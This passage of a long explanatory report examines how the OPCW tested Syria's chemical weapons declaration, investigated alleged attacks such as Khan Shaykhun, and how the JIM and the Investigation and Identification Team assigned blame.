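Masterson argues that members should set a precedent by requesting a challenge inspection. She suggests that the Syrian government may have counted on the lack of one when it judged that it could keep and use some chemical weapons without much risk. A first inspection would show other governments that they cannot count on avoiding one. In the meantime, she proposes that the OPCW hold a mock inspection every year, which would cost little and expose practical problems such as the missing visas. But a mock inspection needs a willing host, so it cannot show a government suspected of violations that its rivals are prepared to request a real one.

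Her argument about deterrence is reasonable, but Syria is an awkward example for it. By the time of the last strikes, the Syrian government had accepted inspection terms wider than Article IX, received inspectors at Barzah, and been bombed twice. None of this stopped the attacks, so the fear of an 84-hour inspection probably would not have either. A precedent might have more effect on a government that was still deciding whether to start a programme and had a factory too large to empty in five days.

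The main argument against requesting the first challenge inspection is that it might go badly. Tucker, who wanted the procedure used, warned that the first inspection would set the tone for all later ones, and that a poorly executed one could weaken the treaty as a deterrent. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official quoted by Greengarden, made a similar point about sending inspectors to Syria at all. If they found nothing, she said, Russia would use that to discredit the OPCW. It would be almost as bad if a state openly refused an inspection, unless the other members were ready to punish it.

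The best first case for a challenge inspection would therefore have a large, fixed target, evidence that the accuser could publish, and a suspect that would probably let the inspectors in. Such cases are rare, and a suspect willing to admit inspectors may well agree to a visit without a formal challenge.

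## How did the Declaration Assessment Team test Syria's declaration?

Syria admitted OPCW inspectors for years without a challenge inspection. According to the OPCW's page *Declaration Assessment Team*, the team (DAT) visited the country 25 times, held more than 150 technical meetings, interviewed more than 70 people and collected more than 160 samples. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration as a result. Yet in June 2024, ten years after the team began work, the Technical Secretariat still could not call the declaration accurate and complete.

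### A team without a treaty article

Syria filed its formal declaration on 23 October 2013, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission, which oversaw the removal of Syria's chemical weapons. Syria had asked for technical assistance, and part of the first OPCW team in Damascus helped Syrian officials prepare the declaration (Trapp, 2015, *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*). OPCW staff then concentrated on destroying equipment and getting the chemicals out of the country. They returned to the declaration in April 2014, when the Director-General sent a group of experts to go through its gaps with the Syrian authorities. That group became the DAT.

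According to Lincoln Daily News, diplomats said that month that Western governments had also waited to voice their long-held suspicion that Syria had left things out of its declaration. The governments had not wanted to give Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, an excuse to slow the shipments. By the time the diplomats spoke, more than 90 per cent of the declared chemicals had left Syria.

Trapp agrees that the team should ideally have started at once, but thinks that other work had to come first in the circumstances. Removing the chemicals first was surely right in the middle of a war, but it meant that Syria had destroyed its declared production equipment months before anyone systematically asked what it had made with it.

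The Director-General set up the Declaration Assessment Team himself, to verify what Syria had declared under the Convention and the special decisions of September 2013. The Convention has no article on such a team, and the members did not vote to create it, but the Executive Council later backed its work. The OPCW's *Outcome of Consultations with the Syrian Arab Republic* (2019) records that in November 2016 the Council demanded that Syria quickly resolve all outstanding issues and told the Director-General to report any remaining doubts at every session.

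Trapp described the DAT in 2015 as a mechanism for supporting governments and helping them apply the Convention correctly. The OPCW's page says its mandate is to verify whether Syria's declarations are accurate and complete. The team did both. The supportive description probably made the team easier for Syria to accept, since a DAT visit was not an accusation and did not require any member state to make one. But whatever access Syria was formally required to give, the team worked through consultations. The Secretariat proposed dates, Syria decided whether to agree to them, and the team depended on Syrian officials to provide documents and make people available.

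### From a gap to an outstanding issue

The team compared the declaration with everything else it could obtain, including Syrian documents, interviews, video and information from other sources. It also visited sites and took samples, which it sent to the OPCW's designated laboratories. Trapp notes that these laboratories had not analysed authentic samples for the OPCW before the Syrian mission, although the Convention had been in force for more than 16 years.

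When the team found an inconsistency, it asked the Syrian National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW, about it. Syria might reply with an explanation, a document or an amendment to its declaration. The team then judged whether the answer was plausible and supported by evidence. If it was, the team closed the issue. Otherwise, the issue stayed on a numbered list, and the two sides discussed it again in the next round of consultations.

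The team did some of these tests without a laboratory. Syria's own records showed that it had produced more of some chemicals than it had declared, according to al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons*, an article on a blog about the Middle East. At one point Syria said that it had used 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of mustard agent for research, which the team found hard to believe because research needs only tiny amounts. Syria also said that it had converted 2,000 or more chemical shells to conventional use and then fired or destroyed them. The team doubted this too, because the conversion would hardly have been worth the expense.

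In March 2019, for example, Syrian officials and the DAT spent four days in The Hague regrouping the outstanding issues and planning activities for each. In April the team spent a week in Syria, where it visited five sites, collected 33 samples and conducted an interview. Syria also gave the team new documents to analyse for a later round. A single question could stay open for years at this pace. The Secretariat gave Syria the results of one set of samples in February 2021 and was still asking for a credible explanation in June 2024.

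### The tally

The DAT had as many open issues in May 2026 as in late 2020, because new issues kept replacing those it closed. McLeish's *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*, a chapter in an arms control yearbook, reports that the team closed three issues after its autumn 2020 round and had 19 left. Jakob's *Allegations of chemical weapons use in Syria*, in the same yearbook, counts 24 issues raised by the end of 2021, of which 4 were resolved and 20 were open. By May 2026, according to the OPCW, the Secretariat had raised 26 issues since 2014, of which 7 were resolved and 19 were open.

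The number of issues is a poor measure of how much was missing. In April 2019 the team noticed gas cylinders beside a road behind a former production plant. Syrian officials said they had declared them, but the Secretariat could not confirm this, so it opened a new issue. An entire plant's undeclared output also counted as a single issue. The OPCW's description of the 19 open issues is more informative because it mentions large quantities of warfare agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that the Secretariat could not verify.

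Syria had amended its declaration 17 times by September 2021, according to al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons*. The first amendments, in 2014, added one production facility and three research and development facilities, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Syria later acknowledged a fourth research facility, research on five more warfare agents, several thousand more munitions and significant further amounts of agent. It also admitted using up large quantities of precursors and munitions in weapons tests. Between 2015 and 2021, the DAT also found undeclared equipment and other items and had them destroyed.

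This is a lot for a team that had to arrange its visits with the government it was checking. But Syria's amendments did not show that the rest of its declaration was correct. In July 2016 the Secretariat reported that it could not verify Syria's explanations for the latest amendments, according to the OPCW's *Conclusions on the Outcome of Consultations with the Syrian Arab Republic* (2016). Many of Syria's new statements changed its earlier account considerably, and some contradicted it. The Secretariat added that the number of issues had risen steadily since the work began.

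### The plant that had supposedly never produced anything

One open issue concerned a production facility that Syria had declared but said it had never used to make chemical weapons. If Syria had made nerve agent there, its declaration was missing some agent, and the Secretariat could not be sure that Syria had destroyed it.

In the autumn of 2020 the DAT reviewed everything it had gathered on the plant since 2014, including samples. It concluded that Syria had produced nerve agents there, loaded them into weapons, or both. The Secretariat asked Syria to declare the exact types and quantities. Syria maintained that it had never used the plant for this purpose, and by December 2021 it had still not supplied the figures.

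The published reports do not name the plant. Al-bab suggests two candidates, both from a *Foreign Policy* article by Colum Lynch, who had seen a confidential DAT report. One is Hafir 1, an underground site on the outskirts of Damascus. Samples from the site showed sarin in the equipment for mixing the agent and pouring it into ballistic missiles, and in two mobile filling units parked above ground. The samples also contained traces of precursors for VX, a more lethal nerve agent. Lynch wrote that Syrian officials gave changing and often contradictory explanations.

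The other candidate is al-Sayed, an underground site about 25 miles west of Homs. Syria said it had intended to mix sarin and fill munitions there but had never completed the project. The site fits the public description of the plant better, but the identification is still a guess. Soil samples from al-Sayed contained traces of sarin's main ingredients.

Syrian officials first said that the traces must have come from used equipment, which sanctions had forced them to install at the site. They also suggested that trucks had carried the chemicals in on their tyres while moving equipment away from the fighting. When neither explanation convinced the team, the officials recalled a top-secret experiment from a decade earlier, for which they had no original documents. It was an attempt to combine sarin and VX in one warhead, and it had failed and caused a large spill.

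The inspectors considered none of this scientifically plausible. Syria also lost credibility by offering the third story only after the first two had failed. Even if true, the story hardly helped Syria, because it described a weapons experiment that officials had apparently not mentioned until they needed to explain the samples.

### Warfare agents that nobody had declared

Syria's initial declaration listed four chemical warfare agents that it had produced or possessed. After consultations with the DAT, it declared a fifth. Samples then pointed to activities involving five more. Syria admitted to research and development on one of these, which left four unexplained in July 2016.

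Ahmet Üzümcü, then the Director-General, had results from 122 samples, according to TheBlaze (2016), which relayed *Foreign Policy*'s account of a leaked report. Some results confirmed what Syria had declared, but most showed unexpected or undeclared compounds. The Secretariat called many of Syria's explanations scientifically or technically implausible. Its published conclusions did not name the agents, but the leaked report mentioned precursors for the nerve agents VX and soman, according to Hot Air's *Surprise* (2016).

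The first press accounts of such findings, in May 2015, disagreed about whether Syria had declared the site. Time, citing a Reuters report, described traces of sarin and VX precursors from an undeclared military research site. A diplomat told the Associated Press (2015) that Syria had declared the site, but not that it had produced sarin and VX there. Both accounts may be partly right. According to Israel National News' *UN chemical inspectors in Syria*, Reuters' sources said the samples came from the Scientific Studies and Research Centre. Syria had declared parts of this centre, but under the articles on permitted activities and protection against chemical weapons. In 2016 the Secretariat concluded that Syria should declare all relevant parts under Article III, which covers weapons programmes.

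In April 2019 Syria acknowledged research and development on some of the undeclared agents whose traces the DAT had found in samples from 2016. The admission, which took three years to obtain, confirmed at least some of the suspicious results. It did not settle how much agent Syria had made, because a trace shows that a chemical or its breakdown product was present but reveals little about quantity or purpose. So the team kept asking for production records and for people who had run the programme.

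A finding from the autumn of 2020 was harder to attribute to small-scale research. The DAT took samples from large storage containers, and laboratories found an undiluted chemical warfare agent that Syria had not declared. The Secretariat said the circumstances might imply undeclared production. Syria's explanation did not satisfy the Secretariat, and the DAT opened a new issue in 2021.

Questions about unexpected chemicals in samples taken at two declared sites between 2020 and 2023 were still open three years later. The monthly OPCW report forwarded in *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2024) describes three rounds of consultations and several exchanges of diplomatic notes about these questions. On 11 June 2024, the Secretariat gave Syria ten days to provide a plausible and verifiable explanation and warned that it might otherwise open further issues. Syria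 replied on the last day.

### How Syria withheld cooperation

The Secretariat acknowledged that Syria kept talking to it throughout the 2016 consultations, but it lacked original documents and conversations with the programme's senior leaders. Without them, it could not establish how large the programme had been, or how much agent Syria had used up or destroyed before joining the Convention. Hart's *Achieving clarity on Syrian chemical weapon declarations to the OPCW* reports that Syria said it did not have the documents. In 2019 the Secretariat was still asking for the reports that subordinates had sent up the chain of command. After Assad's government fell in December 2024, its successors handed over boxes of papers, which gives some reason to doubt Syria's claim that it had no documents.

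The DAT also lost physical evidence. In 2015 it had agreed with Syria to leave the remnants of destroyed munitions and production equipment in place, in case the team needed to examine them. When the team returned to several sites in April 2019, the remnants were gone. A senior military officer said he had ordered them moved to a nearby smelting company. The team could no longer compare the metal with Syria's account of what it had destroyed, and the Secretariat warned that this would reduce the scientific basis for later discussions.

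Visas were a problem from the start. Trapp noted in 2015 that Syria gave multiple-entry visas to only a few OPCW staff, and for only six months at a time. In 2021 the refusal of a visa halted the consultations. The DAT's 24th round, in February, had resolved nothing. The Secretariat proposed another for May, but Syria did not reply until August, when it suggested October. Syria then refused a visa to one member of the team, who had been there several times over the previous seven years.

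The Secretariat replied that Syria had no say in the choice of OPCW experts, and that it would not send the team without this expert. It offered to receive a Syrian delegation in The Hague for three or four days, but said this could not replace a full deployment. No round took place for the rest of the year. Syria's refusal came a few months after the OPCW's members had suspended its voting rights for failing to meet a 90-day deadline on its declaration. Al-bab treats the refusal as part of Syria's response to that suspension, which is plausible.

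The Secretariat gave up a lot by insisting on one expert whom Syria had refused, since the DAT stayed out of Syria for months, although other OPCW investigators still travelled there. But that expert had worked on the case for years, and if the Secretariat had accepted a replacement, Syria could have objected to the next person who knew the file well. By May 2024 the team was working in Damascus again, for its 27th round.

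Syria also reported the loss of two chlorine cylinders that investigators had connected with the attack on Douma. The OPCW wanted to take them to its headquarters, but Syria refused to let them leave the country. Inspectors last examined the cylinders in November 2020. They were then to stay in sealed containers, and the Secretariat told Syria not to open or move the containers without its written consent.

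In July 2021 Syria told the Secretariat that an Israeli missile attack the month before had destroyed both cylinders at a former chemical weapons plant at al-Nasiriyah. The plant was connected with another outstanding issue, and the cylinders were supposed to be in a store 60 kilometres away. The Secretariat asked why Syria had moved them without authorisation and what remained of them. Three years later Syria had not answered. If the attack happened as Syria described it, Syria was not to blame for the strike, but it still had no right to move the cylinders to the plant.

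### Were the questions political?

Syria and Russia described these years differently. At a Security Council meeting in October 2021, Syria's representative argued that the DAT existed to help Syria present its declaration, not to investigate. He called the expert without a visa biased and easy to replace, and said that Syria had met its obligations in record time and wanted to close the file. The Russian representative accused Western states of using the OPCW to punish governments they disliked. The United Nations' *Syria's Declaration of Compliance Still Not in Accordance with Chemical Weapons Convention*, a summary of the meeting, also records an appeal from Niger to end the "cycle of accusation and counter-accusation".

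The complaint that the questions never ended has some basis. When Syria admitted to a new agent, the team had to ask how much it had made, where, and what had happened to it, so a truthful answer could lead to more questions. The Secretariat asked for plausible and verifiable explanations, but a government that really had lost its records might never have been able to account for every shell. The funding was also one-sided. The trust fund that paid for the DAT's work, among other Syrian activities, had donors that by June 2024 included the United States, Britain, France and Germany, but not Russia, China or Iran.

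In 2016, the Secretariat replied that the list grew because Syria's account kept changing. It asked for scientifically plausible information, access to people who had overseen the programme, and an open dialogue, and said that without these, more consultations would probably achieve little. The Secretariat's explanation is the more convincing one. It acknowledged the samples that matched Syria's declaration and closed some of the issues, which it is unlikely to have done if it had wanted to keep accusing Syria indefinitely. Syria's later admissions and the undeclared munitions that inspectors found in 2026 also confirmed some of the Secretariat's suspicions.

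Governments nevertheless interpreted the same findings very differently. According to Hart's survey of the Council's July 2016 session, Switzerland called the sample results alarming, and the United States concluded that the Syrian military had produced, weaponised and stored agents it had never acknowledged. India encouraged further consultations in a spirit of trust. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, joined China in welcoming Syria's continued cooperation. The United States proposed a decision on the findings, but the Council could not reach consensus.

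### What the team learned, and who could read it

The DAT's inquiry covered more than four decades of chemical weapons work at dozens of locations. Its inspectors met staff from a military research centre and learned how Syria filled missiles, what it had tested and which officers had given orders. Unlike a team on a challenge inspection, the DAT could follow a question from one site to another. Most of its questions concerned chemical weapons, which a member state has no right to hide, but a government might still worry about what else inspectors would learn from the same people and buildings.

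The Secretariat kept the detailed results classified and published only summaries. In the summer of 2016 it gave all OPCW members a detailed report classified as "Highly Protected", then gave them a second report on the technical details of each issue and briefed them. The public version was two pages of conclusions. Members of the Security Council received a redacted copy of the first report through the Secretary-General, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 2 August 2016 from the Secretary-General* (2016). In 2019 the Secretariat again put the details in a classified report and published a short summary.

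Under this system, what Syria told the inspectors could reach the United States and every other government in the OPCW. It also reached *Foreign Policy*, which had a 75-page confidential report by August 2016, within weeks of the Council's discussion. A state considering admitting such a team therefore has to expect some of its answers to appear in the press.

The public got too little information to check the Secretariat's reasoning. The official summaries called Syria's explanations implausible without describing them, and did not name the disputed plant or the undeclared agents. An outside chemist needed leaked information to test whether contaminated equipment could explain the traces at al-Sayed. The secrecy made it easier for Russia to dismiss the findings as political, because the Secretariat could not publish most of the evidence that would have rebutted that claim.

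## How did the Fact-Finding Mission establish whether chemical weapons had been used?

While the DAT checked Syria's declaration, a second OPCW team, the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM), investigated reports that someone was still using chemical weapons there. Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü announced the FFM at the end of April 2014, after weeks of reports that helicopters were dropping chlorine on opposition-held villages. The FFM had to determine whether such reports were true, but it had no mandate to say who was responsible.

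### A mission that no state had to request

Only a government can trigger the Convention's own investigation of alleged use, and in 2014 none did. That is probably why Üzümcü relied on his general authority to uphold the Convention's object and purpose. The FFM's report on an attack in Khan Shaykhun, a town in Idlib province, gives that authority as the mission's legal basis (OPCW, 2017). Üzümcü agreed the terms of reference with the Syrian government in letters of 1 and 10 May 2014. The Executive Council endorsed the mission in February 2015 and again that November, and required it to study all available information, whether from Syria or others.

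Because the FFM was not a formal investigation, it could not invoke the wide access rights of one, but it also did not have to issue a final report within 30 days. It spent 12 weeks on Khan Shaykhun and years on some other incidents. It still followed the OPCW's internal procedures for investigations of alleged use, with minor changes to the standard questionnaires.

Both Council decisions, and a Security Council resolution of August 2015, noted that the FFM's task did not include determining who was responsible for using chemical weapons. The most plausible reason is that the mission needed Syria's agreement in 2014, when the Syrian government was the main suspect. A formal investigation would at least have had to report any clues to the weapons' origin. The FFM published laboratory findings on impurities in its samples but drew no conclusions about who had made the agent.

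### From a news report to a laboratory

Staff in The Hague followed the press and social media, collected information from member states, and judged whether a reported attack was credible enough to investigate. The FFM could also learn of new cases during an investigation. According to the OPCW (2017), it was studying an alleged attack in Ltamenah, a town in Hama province, when it learned of another alleged to have happened there on 30 March 2017.

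The team then decided whether to visit the scene. It weighed the scientific value of a visit against the danger, and considered whether witnesses had crossed a border and whether permission and visas would come in time. When the FFM first tried to reach an attack site, in May 2014, a roadside bomb hit its convoy and gunmen opened fire. Because of such dangers, it often investigated attacks in opposition areas from a neighbouring country, where it could meet witnesses and receive samples.

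In the Khan Shaykhun case, the investigators found most of their witnesses through non-governmental organisations, including the Syrian American Medical Society and the Syrian Civil Defence, the volunteer rescuers known as the White Helmets. The investigators recorded the interviews and let each witness describe what happened in their own words before asking follow-up questions. Their files identified witnesses by number instead of name because many feared for their safety.

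Samples needed a chain of custody, a record of everyone who had held them since their collection. If an investigator watched a nurse draw blood and took the vial away, the chain was complete. If a rescue worker dug up soil and brought it across the border, the investigators had to rely on his testimony, photographs and video for everything before the handover. The FFM ranked its evidence accordingly:

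| Rank | What the OPCW included |
|---|---|
| Primary | First-hand testimony; biomedical samples that the team saw being taken and then kept in its custody |
| Secondary | Photographs, videos and documents from witnesses; samples that others collected and documented |
| Tertiary | Poorly documented samples; uncorroborated testimony; open sources; information from governments |

The OPCW's laboratory in Rijswijk, near The Hague, split most samples and sent the portions to two designated laboratories. If one of them had a contaminated instrument or a careless analyst, their results would probably differ.

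### Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017

At about 6:30 a.m., people in Khan Shaykhun heard a warning over hand-held radios that military jets had taken off and were heading towards the area. Witnesses told the FFM that they then heard the swoop of an attacking jet, but no loud explosion. One man saw a boy of about 12 fall in the road near the bakery. After further air strikes nearby, rescuers found many people who had no visible wounds but were suffocating or having muscle spasms. An ambulance driver set off with five casualties but became drowsy at the wheel, and two hours later the ambulance was still close to the site with the casualties inside.

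The FFM heard the news at nine o'clock Dutch time and had a team ready by noon. Two investigators left the next morning for Türkiye (only "a neighbouring country" in the FFM's report), because hospitals there had admitted some of the victims. On the way they learned that three of these patients had died. They attended the autopsies that night and took custody of samples of blood, brain, liver, lung and hair.

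Four colleagues joined them, and on 8 April the team visited three Turkish hospitals. Many patients had already gone home, and most of those who remained were too ill to interview. The investigators watched hospital staff take blood from ten patients and urine from five of them. They interviewed one patient that day and traced two others after their discharge.

By 22 June the FFM had interviewed 34 people and received 48 biomedical and 30 environmental samples. It estimated from hospital records and testimony that about 100 people had died and at least 200 others had survived acute exposure. It twice sent staff to Damascus, where they also discussed visiting Khan Shaykhun, but the FFM never went to the town.

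### What the laboratories found

The laboratories found signs of "sarin or a sarin-like substance" in all three bodies. Sarin breaks down quickly in the body, but some of it stays attached to proteins in the blood for weeks. It loses its fluorine atom when it attaches, and chemists can release it by adding fluoride, which replaces that atom. The test therefore cannot distinguish sarin from a close relative that had a different atom in that place, which is why the finding includes "sarin-like" substances.

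Blood from seven of the ten hospital patients also tested positive, and urine from three of the seven contained sarin's first breakdown product. One of the three patients who tested negative appeared to have ordinary physical injuries, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the laboratories were not finding sarin in everyone from the town.

Medical workers inside Syria supplied samples from 14 people, and blood from 11 of them tested positive. The other three people's blood tested negative, but their other samples contained traces of the breakdown product, so the FFM called their results inconclusive and excluded them. The FFM also noticed that two of the 14 names matched people it knew. One was a patient whose blood its staff had seen being taken in hospital. The other was a witness, who agreed to give a new sample in front of the investigators on 1 May. For both people, DNA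 tests matched the sample from the medical workers to the one taken in front of the FFM, and all four samples tested positive.

This was a good way to check whether the Syrian medical workers had labelled their samples honestly, but it directly confirmed only two of the 11 positive results. The FFM accepted the other nine because they fitted the medical records and testimony, and because the two it could check were genuine.

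The White Helmets provided soil, vegetation, two dead birds and hair from a dead goat. Both designated laboratories found sarin in soil from a crater in the road, along with by-products of its manufacture. The Syrian government also supplied samples, which it said an unnamed volunteer had collected in the town. Its research centre at Barzah found sarin in soil from the crater, and the OPCW's laboratory found it in the same samples. The designated laboratories had not yet tested these samples when the FFM reported.

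On 29 June 2017 the FFM concluded that a large number of people had been exposed to sarin, that the release had probably started at the crater, and that such a release could only be the use of a chemical weapon. It could not establish how the sarin had been delivered, because it had no munition parts. Its report went to the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which had to establish who was responsible, as SIPRI noted at the time. Nine years later, OPCW teams in Syria found munitions resembling those used in the attack, according to cash.ch's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*.

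### Did the FFM need to visit the town?

Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the site and had relied on samples and witnesses from groups close to the opposition. The FFM conceded much of this, acknowledging that it could not choose where to take soil samples, secure the crater or verify the whole chain of custody for samples that others had collected. It also said that a visit became less useful as time passed, especially at a site that anyone could enter.

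Üzümcü said in June that he had decided against a visit because nobody, including the Syrian government, disputed that people had been exposed to sarin or something like it. The FFM only had to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, so he thought a visit would add too little to justify the risk.

The biomedical samples resolve most of the objection about custody, because FFM staff were present when medical personnel took them from the three bodies and from eight living people who tested positive. Anyone who dismisses these results has to suppose that someone poisoned these people with sarin somewhere else or that OPCW staff tampered with the samples, and neither is credible without evidence.

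But a blood test cannot show where a person was poisoned. To connect the victims with Khan Shaykhun, the FFM needed witnesses, hospital records and video, including footage of one of the three people who later died in Türkiye. This evidence is weaker than the blood tests because the FFM found most of its witnesses through organisations that worked in opposition areas, and it did no forensic analysis of the metadata in their photographs and videos.

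The Syrian government's samples help to fill this gap. Their chain of custody was no better than that of the White Helmets' samples, but the government had no obvious reason to fabricate evidence of sarin in a crater that its opponents blamed on its air force. Someone could in theory have contaminated the crater before either side took soil from it, but that would not explain the deaths.

Two witnesses whom the government presented in Damascus gave a different account. One said an armed group had used a house in the town to store weapons and barrels. The other said an explosion woke him at about seven and he saw a cloud over a "chemical warehouse". If they were right, the deaths might have been an accident. Al-Bab (2017) argued that even bombing a store of sarin would not have had the effects seen in the town. The soil results also count against the warehouse explanation, because the government's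 laboratory found sarin in the crater but none in soil from several houses.

A visit would therefore have added little to the finding that someone had used sarin. It could have helped much more to identify who did it, since investigators might have measured the crater and recovered fragments themselves. Üzümcü's reasoning was sound given the FFM's narrow mandate, but the investigators who later had to name a culprit lacked the evidence a visit might have provided. Even a visit does not guarantee agreement. The FFM's findings on the 2018 attack in Douma became its most bitterly disputed, although it did reach the site.

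### When the evidence was weaker

In most other cases, the FFM did not witness blood samples being taken within days of the attack, and it adjusted its wording to the evidence. In June 2018 the OPCW (2018) reported that sarin was "very likely" used in the south of Ltamenah on 24 March 2017, and chlorine at the town's hospital the next day. The FFM based these findings on testimony, patterns of illness and environmental samples. For the 30 March attack on Ltamenah, it had used the phrase "more than likely". It did not give percentages for these phrases, so readers cannot tell how much the likelihoods differ. Chlorine use was especially hard to prove because the gas disperses quickly and many of its traces can have innocent sources.

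Some investigations ended without a finding. The Syrian government said that armed groups had fired shells containing a toxic gas at Aleppo on 24 November 2018, and that many residents had needed treatment. In October 2020 the FFM reported that it could not establish whether anyone had used chemicals as a weapon there. It reached the same conclusion that month about an alleged attack in August 2016 on Saraqib, a town held by the opposition. The FFM left one accusation against each side undecided, which makes it harder to argue that it simply believed whatever the opposition told it.

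By 2024, according to the OPCW, the FFM had covered 74 reported incidents in 21 reports. It found that chemical weapons were used or likely used in 20 of the incidents. It could not establish use in the other 54, often only because too little evidence had survived.

### The cases still open

The OPCW's Office of Special Missions has handled this work since June 2025. Fieldwork in Syria resumed that November, after the change of government, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). In December, a team collected samples and other possible evidence at a site in the Aleppo area connected with one of the allegations.

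The Secretariat has also asked the new authorities about a device allegedly linked to an incident at Tallet al-Kbayneh on 19 May 2019, and requested logs, daily reports and flight records from military sites. Such records could be valuable. At Khan Shaykhun, the FFM had only witnesses' accounts of when aircraft were overhead, and the two sides' witnesses gave times several hours apart.

In March 2026 the OPCW announced that it would "in due course" publish a report on five allegations covering 16 incidents. It is unclear whether the report has appeared. Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General, described "important progress" in Syria to the Conference on 24 November 2026. However, the account of her speech in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) concerns the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, not the 16 incidents.

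## Who named the attackers, and by what authority?

By the summer of 2015 the FFM had confirmed several chlorine attacks in Syria, but it had no mandate to name the attackers. The Security Council gave that task to the new Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), which the OPCW and the United Nations ran together. Russia ended the JIM two years later with its veto. The OPCW's members then created a team of their own by majority vote, and they have disagreed ever since about whether they had the power to do so.

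### A body that needed Russia's consent

The Security Council set up the JIM in August 2015 through resolution 2235, adopted unanimously. The JIM had to identify the individuals, groups or governments that had carried out, organised, sponsored or otherwise been involved in chemical attacks in Syria. It took up cases in which the FFM had already found that chemical weapons had been used or probably used.

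The JIM blamed more than one party, according to the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the decision by which the Conference later replaced the JIM. It held the Syrian armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, in which helicopters dropped chlorine. It blamed the jihadist group Islamic State for attacks at Marea in August 2015 and Um-Housh in September 2016.

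In its last finding, on 26 October 2017, the JIM held the Syrian government responsible for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. It had compared the impurities that the FFM reported in the sarin with precursor from the stockpile Syria gave up in 2014, and concluded that the sarin had most likely been made with Syria's precursor.

Two days earlier, Russia had vetoed an extension of the JIM's mandate. It vetoed two more drafts in mid-November, and the mandate ran out on 17 November. Russia cast its first veto before the JIM had reported on Khan Shaykhun, but after the JIM had blamed Syria for three other attacks. The JIM had the strongest legal basis of all the bodies that investigated attacks in Syria, but it could not continue without the consent of Russia, Syria's main ally.

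### A vote in The Hague

No state has a veto in the OPCW's Conference. On 29 May 2018 Britain and a group of other countries asked for a special session. The Convention requires a third of the membership to support such a request, and *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that more than 64 members, about a third, did so. The session opened on 26 June with 152 states present.

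Under Britain's draft, the Technical Secretariat would have to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment. None of the five amendments won more than 23 votes, and at least 76 states voted against each, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). Russia and China had withdrawn their own draft in favour of one from Burundi. Britain's draft passed, and Burundi then withdrew its own.

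The Conference adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions according to SIPRI. Abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds majority, so the draft needed 71 of the 106 votes cast. If abstentions had counted, it would have needed 88 votes and failed.

Opposition went beyond Syria's allies. The opponents included Syria, Russia, China and Iran, but also India, South Africa, the Philippines, Botswana and Uganda. In *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (Embassy of India in the Netherlands, 2018), India said it had come to strengthen the Convention, which it called one of the most successful disarmament agreements.

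The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) started work in June 2019. It could take only cases in which the FFM had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and on which the JIM had not reported. This division of labour made sense, but it meant that when the FFM could not establish what had happened, nobody at the OPCW could investigate who had done it.

The same decision allowed any member investigating a chemical attack on its own territory to ask the Secretariat for technical help identifying the perpetrators. The help the Secretariat promised Ukraine is presumably based on this provision.

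### How sure did the investigators have to be?

In its first report, the IIT said it would name a perpetrator only if it had enough reliable information, consistent with everything else it knew, for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that the person or entity was involved. It called this standard "reasonable grounds". The OPCW (2020) listed about a dozen UN inquiries that had used it, including those on Myanmar and Eritrea.

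The IIT also called the standard consistent with those used in criminal prosecutions, which is true only of their early stages. Its example from the International Criminal Court is the test for issuing an arrest warrant, while a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A finding by the IIT therefore means that a named unit has a case to answer. In practice, the team seems to have applied a stricter test than reasonable belief. In its first report, it described its conclusions as the only ones it could reasonably reach from the information as a whole.

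The IIT could not summon witnesses or seize documents. It relied on states, organisations and individuals to cooperate, and until December 2024 the Syrian government refused. To guard against hearing only one side, the IIT wrote down rival explanations at the start and looked for evidence that would rule each one out. These always included the Syrian and Russian claim that the government's opponents had staged the attacks. Where possible, the IIT hired outside experts who had not worked on the incident and had them work separately, so that one expert's mistake would not affect another's results.

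The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team defined "perpetrator" broadly, to cover anyone directly or indirectly involved, including governments and armed groups. It noted that staging an attack with a real toxic agent would itself count as using a chemical weapon, so its mandate would have covered the stagers too. The team made no findings on criminal guilt and left the OPCW's governing bodies to decide whether Syria had broken the Convention.

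### Five reports, seven attacks

The first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on Ltamenah within a week in March 2017. The IIT concluded that Su-22 jets of the Syrian air force's 50th Brigade had taken off from the Shayrat base and dropped sarin bombs on 24 March, affecting at least 16 people, and on 30 March, affecting at least 60. It also concluded that a Syrian helicopter from the Hama base had dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the town's hospital on 25 March. The team thought that such strategic operations required orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it could not establish who had given them.

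In its second report, in April 2021, the IIT attributed the 4 February 2018 attack on Saraqib to a Syrian air force helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite unit, according to BBC News' *Syrian air force behind 2018 chlorine attack on Saraqeb, OPCW finds*. In its third report, in January 2023, it blamed the same unit for the attack on Douma, which killed 43 people whom the team could name. The IIT also identified four suspects but did not publish their names, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

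In its fourth report, of February 2024, the IIT concluded that Islamic State had shelled the town of Marea with mustard agent on 1 September 2015. The fifth report, of January 2026, covered a chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita, a town north of Hama, on 1 October 2016. The team again named the Syrian air force and the Tiger Forces as the attackers. A Syrian government helped the IIT for the first time in this investigation, and the published report explains the team's reasoning in unusual detail.

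### From a dented cylinder to a helicopter unit

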